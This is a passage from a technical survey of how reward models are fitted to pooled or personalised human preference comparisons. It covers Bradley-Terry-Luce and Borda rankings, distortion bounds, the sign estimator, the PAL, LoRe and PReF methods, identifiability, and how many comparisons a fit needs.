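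### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", meaning anything that influences annotators' answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that a BTL reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda count, which is the average probability that an output beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. The theorem assumes that the data are unlimited, annotators compare all pairs equally often, and the reward can take any value for each output.

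The proof uses the fact that, where the loss is lowest, its derivative with respect to each output's reward is zero. This derivative is the sum, over all opponents, of the predicted win rate minus the actual one. The BTL fit therefore gets every output's total win rate right even when it gets the individual rates wrong. For the shortest reply in the example, the predicted rates of 0.51 and 0.74 have the same sum as the actual rates of 0.54 and 0.71. Since the predicted total rises with an output's reward, ranking outputs by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. The three average win rates in the example are 0.626, 0.611 and 0.263.

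The classifiers of Sun and colleagues also rank outputs by average win rate, so they combine people's preferences in the same way as BTL.

BTL can fail to rank the output with the highest mean utility first even when a majority prefers that output to every alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three outputs. Output A has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has utility 2 for everyone. People always choose the output they prefer. A has the highest mean utility (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But 90% prefer B to C, which gives B a higher average win rate than A, so the BTL reward ranks B first.

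If people choose without noise, an output's Borda count is also the average of its percentile in each person's ranking of the pool. A person who cares enormously about one output can therefore do no more for it than rank it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less, even though the few users who need it lose far more than the others gain.

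Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the BTL ranking agrees with mean utility if the differences between people's utilities and the mean are independent across outputs and have the same distribution for each output. An output with a higher mean then has a better chance of being preferred to any given alternative. Independence fails when people differ in their taste for a feature. In the two-group example, a person who likes the longest reply more than average always likes the shortest one less than average.

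Borda's rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the two-group example, people with an ideal of 3 prefer the middle reply to the shortest one. When they answer honestly, they choose the middle reply over the longest one 27% of the time. If they chose it 40% of the time instead, its average win rate would rise above the shortest reply's and it would rank first.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the reward

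The Borda result requires equal numbers of each pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that, in general, the BTL loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the actual and predicted choice probabilities for each pair, where the weight is the pair's frequency in the data. Their proof groups the two possible results of each comparison, so that each pair's contribution to the loss is a cross-entropy. This cross-entropy is the sum of the divergence and the entropy of the actual choices, which does not depend on the reward.

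When no reward can match every rate, the fit is most accurate on the pairs that annotators see most often. Suppose annotators in the two-group example compare the two shorter replies half as often as each of the other pairs. The rewards become about −0.02, 0 and −1.04, and the middle reply moves to first place, although nobody's preferences have changed. Even when all labels follow one latent reward, the fitted values depend on how developers select the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows this for datasets whose winners are the best of N candidates.

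Disagreement does less damage when people share a reward and differ only in how reliably they follow it. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model this case by multiplying the shared reward by a scale that depends on the annotator. An annotator with a large positive scale chooses consistently, one with a scale near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the worse output. If all scales are positive, an output with a higher reward has a higher pooled win rate against every opponent. A BTL model fitted to the pooled choices then ranks the outputs correctly if every pair is compared equally often, although its probabilities are wrong.

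This guarantee requires a reward that can take any value for each output. It can fail if the reward must be a weighted sum of two features. For example, suppose half the annotators have weights of 1 and 2, and the other half, who are more consistent, have weights of 5 and 10, so everyone values the second feature twice as much as the first. In half the comparisons, the outputs differ by one unit of the first feature only, and in the other half by one unit of the second only. The output with more of the feature wins 86.2% of the first group and 94.0% of the second. These rates give fitted weights of 1.83 and 2.76, so the second feature's weight is only 1.5 times the first's. If one output has one more unit of the second feature than another and 1.7 fewer units of the first, all annotators prefer it, by 0.3 or 1.5 units of utility, but the fitted reward scores it 0.36 lower.

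In this example the linear fit contradicts a unanimous preference. Social choice theorists state minimum standards for combining preferences, such as respect for unanimity, as axioms. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and co-authors treat fitting a reward model as a voting rule over outputs described by features, and argue that BTL and its broad generalisations fail basic axioms. A neural reward model is more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, but it too must use one function for all outputs.

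### How much mean utility can be lost

No alternative to BTL can always recover the ranking by mean utility from pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two outputs, A and B, and two possible populations. In the first population, half the people value B three units more than A and the other half value it one unit less, so B has the higher mean. In the second, half value B one unit more than A and the other half value it three units less, so A has the higher mean. If people always choose the output they prefer, the comparisons split evenly in both cases. Any algorithm must therefore give the same answer for both populations, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

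People whose choices are noisy reveal a little more, since they are less consistent when they care less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much this helps. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person follows their own BTL model, choosing A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where a higher β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the highest achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the possible mean utility.

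If each person answers one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which every pooled rate is one half. For β = 5, 2.5% of people have utility 1 for a special output and 0 for all others, while everyone else has utility 0 for the special output and 0.01 for each of the others. The few consistent votes for the special output balance the many nearly random votes against it. Its mean utility is 0.025 and that of each other output is 0.010, a ratio of 2.5. Because the pooled rates are all equal, a method can pick out the special output only by chance.

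Once each person answers two or more comparisons, this argument no longer covers every method, because a method could use the links between one person's answers. It still covers any method, including the pooled BTL fit, that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to an output that loses to every other output.

To bound the loss from above, Gölz and colleagues replace the logistic curve with straight lines. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

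σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv)

where 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. The right-hand side is linear in u and v, so averaging over people turns a statement about pooled win rates into one about mean utilities. One use of the inequality costs a factor of 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound above.

The proof for Nash learning from human feedback uses the inequality only once. The method looks for a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats in more than half of the pooled comparisons, so its distortion is the smallest possible. RLHF without a penalty picks the output with the highest Borda count, and its proof uses the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

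| β | Consistency at the widest utility gap | Minimum distortion of any method | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The upper bound for Borda may be too high. Gölz and colleagues prove only that Borda's distortion is at least about β, or twice the minimum, when β is large.

RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the language model close to its starting version. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, most people like output C best and slightly prefer A to B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which usually wins. Because of the minority's votes, B can beat C slightly more often than A does, so B receives a higher reward than A although its mean utility is far lower. If the starting model almost never produces C, training cannot raise C's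 probability by much and shifts probability from A to B instead. The distortion grows exponentially with β, whereas Nash learning keeps its minimum distortion. The construction requires annotators to see mostly outputs that the starting model rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared outputs come from the starting model.

These figures are worst cases. If the utilities in the two-group example are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, β is 4 and the mean utilities of the three replies are 0.72, 0.75 and 0.28. BTL picks the shortest reply, which has 96% of the best mean utility, a ratio of 1.04. Nash learning picks the same reply because that reply beats both others in the pooled comparisons.

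### An estimator of mean utility

Since no method works for every population, researchers can only recover mean utility by making restrictive assumptions about how people differ. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the mean, that each person chooses by their own BTL model, and that each comparison comes from a random person. Under these assumptions, the output with the higher mean utility wins more than half of the pooled comparisons. The sign estimator therefore picks the reward function that orders the most comparisons correctly, regardless of how large the score differences are.

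In the proof, the pooled probability that A beats B is an increasing function of t, the mean utility of A minus that of B. When t is zero, the probability is one half, because symmetry makes a deviation in favour of A as likely as an equal deviation in favour of B. The probability is therefore above one half when t is positive and below it when t is negative.

Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry condition for each output separately, but the argument depends on the stronger condition that the difference between two outputs is symmetric. Suppose three equally common types of people have deviations from the mean of (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) for outputs A and B. Each output's deviations are symmetric, but the differences, A minus B, are −1, −1 and 2, which are not symmetric. With equal means, A then wins 47% of comparisons instead of 50%. In their linear model, Aouad and colleagues require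 the whole vector of weights to be symmetric, which is enough.

The ideal point model with squared distance also meets the condition whenever the ideal points are symmetric around their average, because the difference in utility between two replies is linear in the ideal point. The two-group example is symmetric only if the groups are equally large. When the larger group's share is 72%, the sign estimator follows the pooled rate of 0.54 and ranks the shortest reply first, as BTL does. The sign estimator makes this mistake whenever that share is between 66% and 75%, a wider range than BTL's.

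Aouad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a population in which, for instance, 70% of people value an option at 1 and 30% value it at −10, relative to an alternative worth 0. The option's mean utility is −2.3, but it wins 51% of the pooled comparisons, so BTL ranks it above the alternative. The example shows how pooling data can hide strong minority preferences. The new sign estimator does not correct this, because with only two options it uses the same 51% and produces the same ranking.

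They also derive how BTL weights people when utilities are linear in an output's features and the feature differences between compared outputs are normally distributed. The fitted weight vector points in the direction of a weighted average of people's weight vectors. Each person's weight in this average is the mean variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose one output over the other. An undecided person at p = 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, and someone who chooses one side 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01. The result follows from a property of the normal distribution. If X is the feature difference and w is a person's weight vector, the average of σ(X·w)X is proportional to w times the average slope of σ, and the slope at each point is p(1 − p).

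For linear utilities, Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator's error falls as the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. They also tested the estimator on "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real ones, without imposing symmetry. Its ranking disagreed with the population's mean ranking on 8% of comparisons, against 12% for the standard BTL fit. This is a useful gain, but a test on simulated people can't establish whether real annotators' utilities are close enough to symmetric.

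### The case for a single reward

A developer who deploys one language model for everyone has to combine people's preferences, and every way of doing so disappoints somebody. In the two-group example, giving each group its favourite reply would produce a mean utility of 0. The best shared reply produces a mean of −1, and the reply selected using BTL produces −1.12. Most of the loss, 1 out of 1.12, therefore comes from having to share a reply.

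Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a similar case with two responses and two equally common types of people. Each type has utility 1 for a different response and 0 for the other. Any shared mixture of the responses has a mean utility of one half, while a system given each user's type can reach 1. Their algorithm requires developers to know the relevant groups and their members in advance. It achieves the minimum distortion of Gölz and colleagues in every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test that simulated one comparison per respondent from human ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under Nash learning.

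Mean utility is also a contestable standard for judging BTL. Aouad and colleagues justify it with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi's conditions lead to a weighted sum of people's utilities but do not determine the weights, so someone still has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's loss. In the two-group example, giving the smaller group's utilities 15% less weight is enough to put the shortest reply first.

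The models of Gölz and Aouad and their colleagues use the noise in people's choices as the unit for comparing their utilities. In these models, a person who chooses more consistently has larger utility differences and so counts for more in the mean. Liu and colleagues interpret the same consistency as rationality or expertise. Choice data alone cannot show whether a consistent annotator cares more about the result or reads more carefully.

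A developer could also reject mean utility on purpose. In the example, 72% of people like the shortest reply best, so it beats both alternatives in a vote, and many people would consider that reason enough to choose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a system that caters to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda count limits how much any one person can influence the ranking.

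These arguments support using a single reward, but not the BTL reward in particular. BTL's ranking of two outputs depends on which other outputs the developer included. In the three-output example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, BTL ranks B above A only because B does well against C. If the developer leaves C out, A moves into first place, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

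## How the two kinds of reward model are fitted

The pooled BTL fit finds a single reward function that minimises the BTL loss on records containing only a prompt, the winner and the loser. Because the fit uses no information about the annotator, there is nothing to fit for a new person, who gets the same scores as everybody else.

A method that gives people different rewards also needs an annotator identifier in each record. A worker number is enough, because the identifier only has to show which answers came from the same person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotator identities and labels for types of people are often missing in practice. Without them, a developer can still fit an ideal point model, but only with one ideal point for everyone, which is again a shared utility.

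### PAL, step by step

PAL is the method with which Chen and colleagues fit ideal points to the outputs of language and image models. One of its two variants, PAL-A, gives each person a single ideal point for all prompts. The fit goes through these steps:

1. A foundation model, meaning a large pretrained network, turns the prompt and the output into an embedding x.
2. A small network f maps the embedding into a learned space, where ordinary distance is supposed to match people's sense of similarity. In the experiments on text summaries, f has two layers and returns 512 numbers.
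3. The population shares K prototypes p₁, …, p_K, which are points in the embedding space. Each person has K weights, none of them negative, that add up to one. The person's ideal point is the weighted average a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K.
4. The reward of an output for this person is −|f(x) − f(a)|².
5. For each recorded choice, the developer subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's and puts the difference into a loss such as −log σ.
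6. Gradient descent adjusts f, the prototypes and everybody's weights together, in small random batches of comparisons.

PAL's own papers define the reward as the squared distance, without the minus sign used in step 4, so a smaller reward means a more preferred output. Chen and colleagues suggest in a footnote to their preprint that this reward can be thought of as a cost.

Suppose that only length matters, f leaves its input unchanged, and the prototypes lie at 1 and 3 (in hundreds of words). A person with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 has an ideal length of 2.2. If they pick a reply of length 2 over one of length 3, the difference in rewards is 0.60 and the loss is 0.44. Gradient descent reduces the loss by lowering the ideal length, partly by shifting this person's weight towards the prototype at 1, which affects nobody else, and partly by lowering both prototypes, which affects everyone who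 gives them weight. If other people's answers move the prototypes back up, only the change in this person's weights remains. Over many comparisons, the prototypes and f come to represent what people have in common, and the weights represent how they differ.

Chen and colleagues store K unrestricted numbers per person and convert them to weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of the K exponentials. This keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. They set the learning rate for these numbers 50 times as high as the learning rate for f, so that people can move between prototypes early in training. They train only the small networks, the prototypes and the weights in the Tiny version, and also train the foundation model in the Large version.

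The loss does not have to come from the BTL probability. Chen and colleagues do not fix the link function, and in one experiment they train PAL-A with a hinge loss, which is zero when the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by at least a fixed margin. A model trained this way ranks outputs but gives no choice probabilities. For the summaries, they use the logistic loss at every token, with more weight on later tokens.

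For a new person, the developer freezes f and the prototypes and fits only the K weights to that person's answers. With two prototypes, this requires estimating only one number. Before the person has answered anything, the developer can use the average ideal point of the people in the training data as an estimate of theirs.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot represent a new person whose ideal lies outside the region that the prototypes span. With prototypes at 100 and 300 words, a new person who wants 600 words gets an ideal of at most 300, however many questions they answer.

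### A fixed point or a direction for each prompt

PAL-B makes the person's target depend on the prompt. Each prototype is now a function g_k that turns the prompt's embedding into a direction, a vector of length one. The person's own direction for the prompt c is the weighted average

z(c) = w₁g₁(c) + … + w_K g_K(c)

and the reward of an output is the scalar product z(c)·f(x), where f now maps the output alone to a vector of length one. (The published formula again has the opposite sign, which the fit can absorb by reversing every g_k.) The training loop and the procedure for new people are the same as in PAL-A.

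In this formula, the vectors f(x) have length one and z(c) is at most that long, so two rewards can differ by no more than 2. With a plain logistic link, no predicted probability can exceed σ(2), or 88%. A developer who expects more decisive choices has to add a sensitivity constant to the link. Averaging prototypes that point in different directions also makes z(c) shorter. For example, if a person gives a weight of one half to each of two prototypes at right angles, z(c) has length 0.71. The model therefore tends to predict less consistent choices for people with mixed tastes than for people who match one prototype, but real people may not behave this way.

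If f is linear and the embeddings of the prompt and the output are separate parts of one vector, the prompt in PAL-A can shift the best output only by the same amount for everybody. If Anna wants 100 more words than Ben on one prompt, she wants 100 more on every prompt. PAL-B has no such restriction, so Anna can want a longer legal explanation than Ben but a shorter recipe. A non-linear f relaxes the restriction on PAL-A, as does an embedding computed from the prompt and the output together, which Chen and colleagues use for text.

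Chen and colleagues call PAL-B the "reliable default choice". They got PAL-A to perform competitively in most settings, but warn that it may take more engineering effort. With one small frozen language model, for instance, PAL-A predicted choices between summaries barely better than chance, while PAL-B was right about 80% of the time. PAL-B is still an ideal point model. Because f(x) has length one, the reward equals minus half the squared distance between f(x) and z(c), plus a constant that is the same for every output. The reward is highest when f(x) points in the direction of z(c). But this is the spherical case, in which the ideal point model and the linear model coincide.

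### Weighted sums of shared rewards

Two other methods personalise rewards without mentioning ideal points. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, keep the BTL probability and give each person a weighted sum of K shared reward functions:

r(x) = w₁R₁(x) + … + w_K R_K(x)

The idea comes from recommender systems. If N people each had a reward for each of M items, the rewards would form a table with N rows and M columns. The low-rank assumption is that every row is a linear combination of the same K rows, where K is small. Language models can produce far too many outputs to give each its own column, so a network has to compute the K shared rewards for each output from its text.

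In their experiments, Bose and colleagues use the simplest such network, in which each shared reward is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in a frozen embedding. For five shared rewards and 643 people, their formulas give about 24,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.4 million for PAL. Nearly all of the difference comes from PAL's two-layer network f. They also describe versions of LoRe that use a small non-linear network or partially retrain the language model, so the saving is not specific to weighted sums.

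LoRe's loss averages over each person's comparisons and then sums these averages, so an annotator with 4,000 comparisons has the same weight as one with 50. In the pooled BTL fit and in PAL, every comparison counts equally, so the first annotator has 80 times the weight of the second. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRe's released code also contains an optional penalty, absent from the published loss, that pulls the shared rewards towards the pretrained reward model.

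LoRe's weights, like PAL's, are non-negative and sum to one. With a single shared reward, everyone therefore has the same preferences. Representing two people with opposite tastes requires two shared rewards, one the negative of the other. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which suggests using LoRe to build a "jury" of personal reward models, keeps this restriction.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which also models each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards but allows weights of any size and sign. A shared reward for formality can then have a positive weight for a person who likes formal replies and a negative weight for a person who dislikes them.

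### Why the joint fit is unstable

Shenfeld and colleagues found that training the shared rewards and the personal weights together gave very different results from one run to the next. They trace this to the formula multiplying the two unknowns together. In the smallest case, one person has a weight λ, and the winner and loser of a comparison differ by φ on the only shared reward, so the loss is −log σ(λφ). The loss is 0.02 when λ and φ are both 2 or both −2, but 0.69 halfway between, where both are 0. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex, and gradient descent may settle in different places depending on where it starts. Both gradients are zero at the midpoint, so training that starts close to it makes slow progress.

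Methods with prototypes have a similar problem. If all prototypes start in the same place and everyone starts with equal weights, changing the weights does not move the ideal points. The prototypes also receive identical updates, so they never separate, and the result is a pooled fit with K copies of one prototype. PAL avoids this by using random starting values, but these make the result depend on chance.

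PReF calculates a starting point instead of using a random one. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the answers in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each pair of outputs, where 1 means the person preferred the first output and 0 means they preferred the second. A singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the product of two narrow matrices that best approximates this matrix. One of the two provides starting weights for the people, and the other provides starting values for the pairs. The developer trains the reward network to reproduce the pair values, then uses the BTL loss to refine the network and the weights together.

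Suppose four people judge three pairs, and two of them always choose the first output (rows of 1s in the matrix) while the other two always choose the second (rows of 0s). The decomposition gives the first two people a weight of 1.11, the other two a weight of 0, and each pair a value of 0.90. These starting values separate the groups correctly, but they imply that the second group is indifferent, since a weight of 0 gives a probability of one half. The refinement has to make those weights negative.

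The refinement penalizes the squared size of the personal weights. Without this penalty, Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the weights or the shared rewards tended to grow very large, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. They trained ten models with each version of the method. Performance varied much more between runs without the SVD, especially for new people, and it also varied more without the penalty.

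The matrix is informative only if several people judge the same pairs. Most preference datasets lack this overlap, and Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed without it. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and various language models, has so little overlap that they used a language model to simulate the participants and generate about 110,000 more judgments. Even then, the matrix was only about 3% full. PAL and LoRe can run without shared pairs because they compare people through the embeddings of different outputs, but this makes them more dependent on the embeddings.

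### Fitting a new person

For a new person, all these methods freeze what people share and fit the personal weights. This step is much easier than the joint fit. In LoRe, PReF and PAL-B, the reward is linear in the weights, so with a logistic loss the problem is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local minima. (LoRe and PAL-B add the restriction on the weights, which does not change this.)

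PReF also chooses the questions, by looking for the pair of outputs whose predicted preference is most uncertain given the answers so far. If all earlier pairs differed in length but hardly in formality, the person's weight on formality is still unknown, and the next pair should differ in formality. The developer can have a language model write such a pair. In a simulation by Shenfeld and colleagues, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

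A few answers still leave a person's weights uncertain, and a single best estimate does not show this uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises LoRe and PReF for this reason, and for estimating each person's weights without using the patterns in other people's. Eldagla and colleagues deal with the second problem by splitting the weights into a population part and a personal deviation. The fit penalises the deviation, so the reward for a person with few answers stays close to the shared reward unless those answers justify moving away. Setting all deviations to zero gives everyone the same reward, so comparing the model with and without them directly tests whether the personal part improves predictions.

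The table lists the main differences between the methods.

| Method | Extra data beyond prompt, winner and loser | Shared part | Personal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled BTL | None | One reward function | None |
| PAL-A | Annotator identifier | f and K prototype points | K weights, positive, sum of one |
| PAL-B | Annotator identifier | f and K functions from prompts to directions | K weights, positive, sum of one |
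| LoRe | Annotator identifier | K reward functions | K weights, non-negative, sum of one |
| PReF | Annotator identifier and pairs judged by several people | K reward functions | K weights of any sign |

### How close the methods are

Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's formula. Substituting the definition of z(c) into PAL-B's reward gives

z(c)·f(x) = w₁ (g₁(c)·f(x)) + … + w_K (g_K(c)·f(x))

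Each term in brackets is a reward shared by everyone, and only the weights depend on the person. PAL-B restricts the shared rewards to scalar products of a prompt vector and an output vector, while LoRe allows any function.

They do not say the same of PAL-A, whose formula contains a squared distance. If f is linear, however, PAL-A has this form as well, as a short calculation shows. Let d(x, p) stand for |f(x) − f(p)|², and let a be the weighted average of the prototypes. Because f is linear, f(a) is the same weighted average of the points f(p_k). For any weighted average, the mean squared distance to the separate points equals the squared distance to their average plus the spread of the points around it:

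w₁d(x, p₁) + … + w_K d(x, p_K) = d(x, a) + S, where S = w₁d(a, p₁) + … + w_K d(a, p_K)

S does not depend on the output x, so it cancels when the person compares two outputs. PAL-A with a linear f therefore makes the same predictions as a weighted mixture of K shared rewards, each equal to the negative squared distance to one prototype.

For the person with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on prototypes at 1 and 3, the mixture gives the reply of length 2 a reward of −(0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = −1.00 and the reply of length 3 a reward of −(0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0) = −1.60. The difference is 0.60, the same as before. The same algebra gave the mean utility of a divided population, so this person ranks outputs in the same order as the mean utility of a population in which 40% of members have an ideal of 1 and 60% have an ideal of 3.

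The K rewards in this mixture all contain the term −|f(x)|² and differ only in a part that is linear in x. PAL-A with a linear f therefore consists of a quadratic penalty that everyone shares and a linear part that varies between people. LoRe with a linear map on the same embeddings has the linear part without the penalty. When both methods use linear maps, the choice between ideal points and weighted sums depends only on whether the shared penalty improves predictions.

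This linear version is older than PAL. *One for All* (2022) fits one metric for everyone and a separate, unrestricted ideal point for each person. PAL-A adds the prototypes, which reduce the number of unknowns per person from the embedding dimension to K.

A non-linear f breaks the equality, because PAL-A averages the prototypes before applying f. Suppose f maps a length L, in hundreds of words, to the point (L, L²). It maps prototypes at 1 and 3 to (1, 1) and (3, 9). A person with equal weights has an ideal length of 2, which f maps to (2, 4), so a 200-word reply is perfect for them. A mixture of the two prototype rewards would instead put the person at the midpoint of the mapped prototypes, (2, 5). The squared distance from that point is 1 for the 200-word reply but only 0.07 for a 220-word reply, so the mixture would give the longer reply the higher reward.

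When f is non-linear, the reward is still a shared penalty plus a personal part that is linear in the features f(x). But the number of shared functions can now be as large as the dimension of the learned space, which is 512 in the text experiments. The person's coefficients also depend non-linearly on the weights, so fitting a new person may now involve local minima. If PAL-A averaged the points f(p_k) instead, the equality with a mixture of K rewards would hold for every f.

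### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Many different sets of fitted numbers predict the same choices, and how many depends on the method. The numbers therefore don't by themselves establish facts about people, such as that a prototype represents readers who prefer terse responses, that an axis measures formality, or that a person's ideal lies at a particular point.

PReF has the most freedom in how its rewards and weights can be chosen. Shenfeld and colleagues note that any invertible matrix can recombine the shared rewards without changing anyone's preferences, as long as its inverse recombines the weights. For example, a person with weights of 2 on formality and 1 on length has the same preferences as one with weights of 1.5 on "formality plus length" and 0.5 on "formality minus length". Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the main axes of the learned rewards, and it gave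 labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", close to the traits they had used to build the data. This is encouraging, but another recombination would fit the choices equally well and could have different main axes. Eldagla and colleagues, whose weights can also have any sign, therefore interpret only the shared reward as a whole and each person's reward as a whole, since no recombination can change these.

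Requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one removes much of this freedom, but not all of it. Suppose all annotators have ideal lengths between 1.5 and 2.5. Prototypes at 1 and 3 can represent them all, and so can prototypes at 0 and 4. A person with an ideal of 1.5 has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 with the first pair, and 0.625 and 0.375 with the second. A prototype therefore may not correspond to a real type of person. Both pairs fit the training data equally well, but only the prototypes at 0 and 4 can represent a new person with an ideal of 3.5, which lies outside the range from 1 to 3.

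The ideal point is easiest to interpret when the embedding is fixed and f is linear, since the outputs then have known positions. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020) proves that, for a given learned metric, the ideal point is identifiable exactly when the metric is positive definite, meaning that every direction in the space affects the distance. If a feature has no effect on the distance, the developer cannot recover the person's ideal amount of it, and if the effect is small, the estimate can be very inaccurate. The comparisons determine the product of the metric and the ideal point, up to a constant. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) calls this the pseudo-ideal point, and the developer has to divide it by the metric to get the ideal point. If a feature has a weight of 0.01 in the metric, an error of 0.01 in the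 product becomes an error of 1 in the ideal point.

Whether comparisons determine the scale of the metric depends on what the developer assumes about noise. If people answer without noise, multiplying all distances by the same constant changes neither the ideal point nor the ranking of outputs, so the comparisons cannot determine that constant. With a fixed logistic link, how consistently people answer determines it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a similar situation for BTL rewards, where fixed noise leaves only an additive constant undetermined, but a model that also learns how much each output's utility varies leaves the scale undetermined too. The same happens in PAL if the link is not fixed, because doubling the rewards and halving the steepness of the link gives the same probabilities.

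A flexible network f brings back most of the freedom that the ideal point model seemed to remove. It can rotate or reflect the learned space or move its origin without changing any distance. It can also stretch the space in one direction and compensate in another. The table shows two maps of the same three replies. The person from the earlier examples has an ideal point at 2.2 in the one-dimensional map and at (1.1, 0) in the two-dimensional map.

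| Length of reply | Position in one dimension | Squared distance from 2.2 | Position in two dimensions | Squared distance from (1.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.44 | (2, 4.90) | 24.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | (4, 3.87) | 23.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.64 | (6, 0) | 24.01 |

Both maps have the same differences between squared distances, so they give the same predicted probabilities. This holds for everyone, provided that a person with an ideal of t in one dimension is placed at (t/2, 0) in two. But the maps are easy to interpret in opposite ways. In one dimension, the person is among the replies, and one of them is nearly perfect for that person. In two dimensions, the person is far from every reply and seems to want less on the first axis than even the shortest reply offers.

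The distance between a person and an output therefore does not measure how satisfied the person is, and a developer cannot compare these distances across people to find out who is poorly served. The choices do determine how much more a person likes one output than another, given a fixed link and enough data. In both maps, this person ranks the reply of length 2 first, then 3, then 1. To describe what someone prefers, a developer should have the model rank a varied set of real outputs for that person and read those at the top and bottom.

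## How many comparisons the fit needs

Even unlimited comparisons leave parts of a fitted model undetermined. The number of comparisons needed to estimate the rest depends mainly on how many unknown parameters the model has. The main example in this section has 100 outputs, each described by 10 features. For fits to a population, it also has 1,000 people and three prototypes.

### Counting the possible rankings

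Suppose one person answers every comparison according to a fixed ranking of the 100 outputs, and the developer knows nothing about the outputs. There are 100! possible rankings, or about 10^158. Each answer has two possible results, so the developer cannot count on it to rule out more than half of the remaining rankings. Guaranteeing that the developer finds the right one therefore takes at least log₂(100!), or about 525, answers. Standard sorting algorithms come close to this minimum, which grows like n log n for n outputs.

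*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows that the minimum is much lower if the outputs have known positions and the person always prefers the nearer one. The 100 outputs form 4,950 pairs. Each pair has a plane halfway between its two outputs, and these planes cut the space into regions, one for each possible ranking. The nth output adds n − 1 planes, each of which splits the regions it crosses. In D dimensions, the number of regions grows like n to the power 2D, far slower than n!, so the minimum number of answers grows like D log n. In 10 dimensions, 100 outputs give about 10^30 regions, which lowers the minimum from 525 answers to about 100.

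The advantage of needing fewer comparisons shrinks as the number of dimensions rises, and disappears at 99 dimensions, where every ranking of the 100 outputs becomes possible. A 4,096-dimensional embedding would therefore not reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank 100 outputs, unless the person's preferences depended on only a few directions in it.

### Choosing the questions

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm gets within a constant factor of the minimum number of comparisons by skipping every question whose answer it can work out. It takes the outputs in random order and pairs each new output with all the earlier ones. It asks about a pair only if the pair's bisecting plane crosses the region where the ideal point must lie, because otherwise the earlier answers already imply the result.

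After k outputs, the region is usually so small that a new plane crosses it with a probability of order D/k². The next output forms k pairs, so it needs about D/k questions. Adding these up over all n outputs gives about D log n. This average treats all possible rankings as equally likely. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the outputs can require n − 1 questions. In simulations with 100 outputs and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum. For 10 dimensions, twice the minimum is about 200 questions, out of 4,950 possible pairs.

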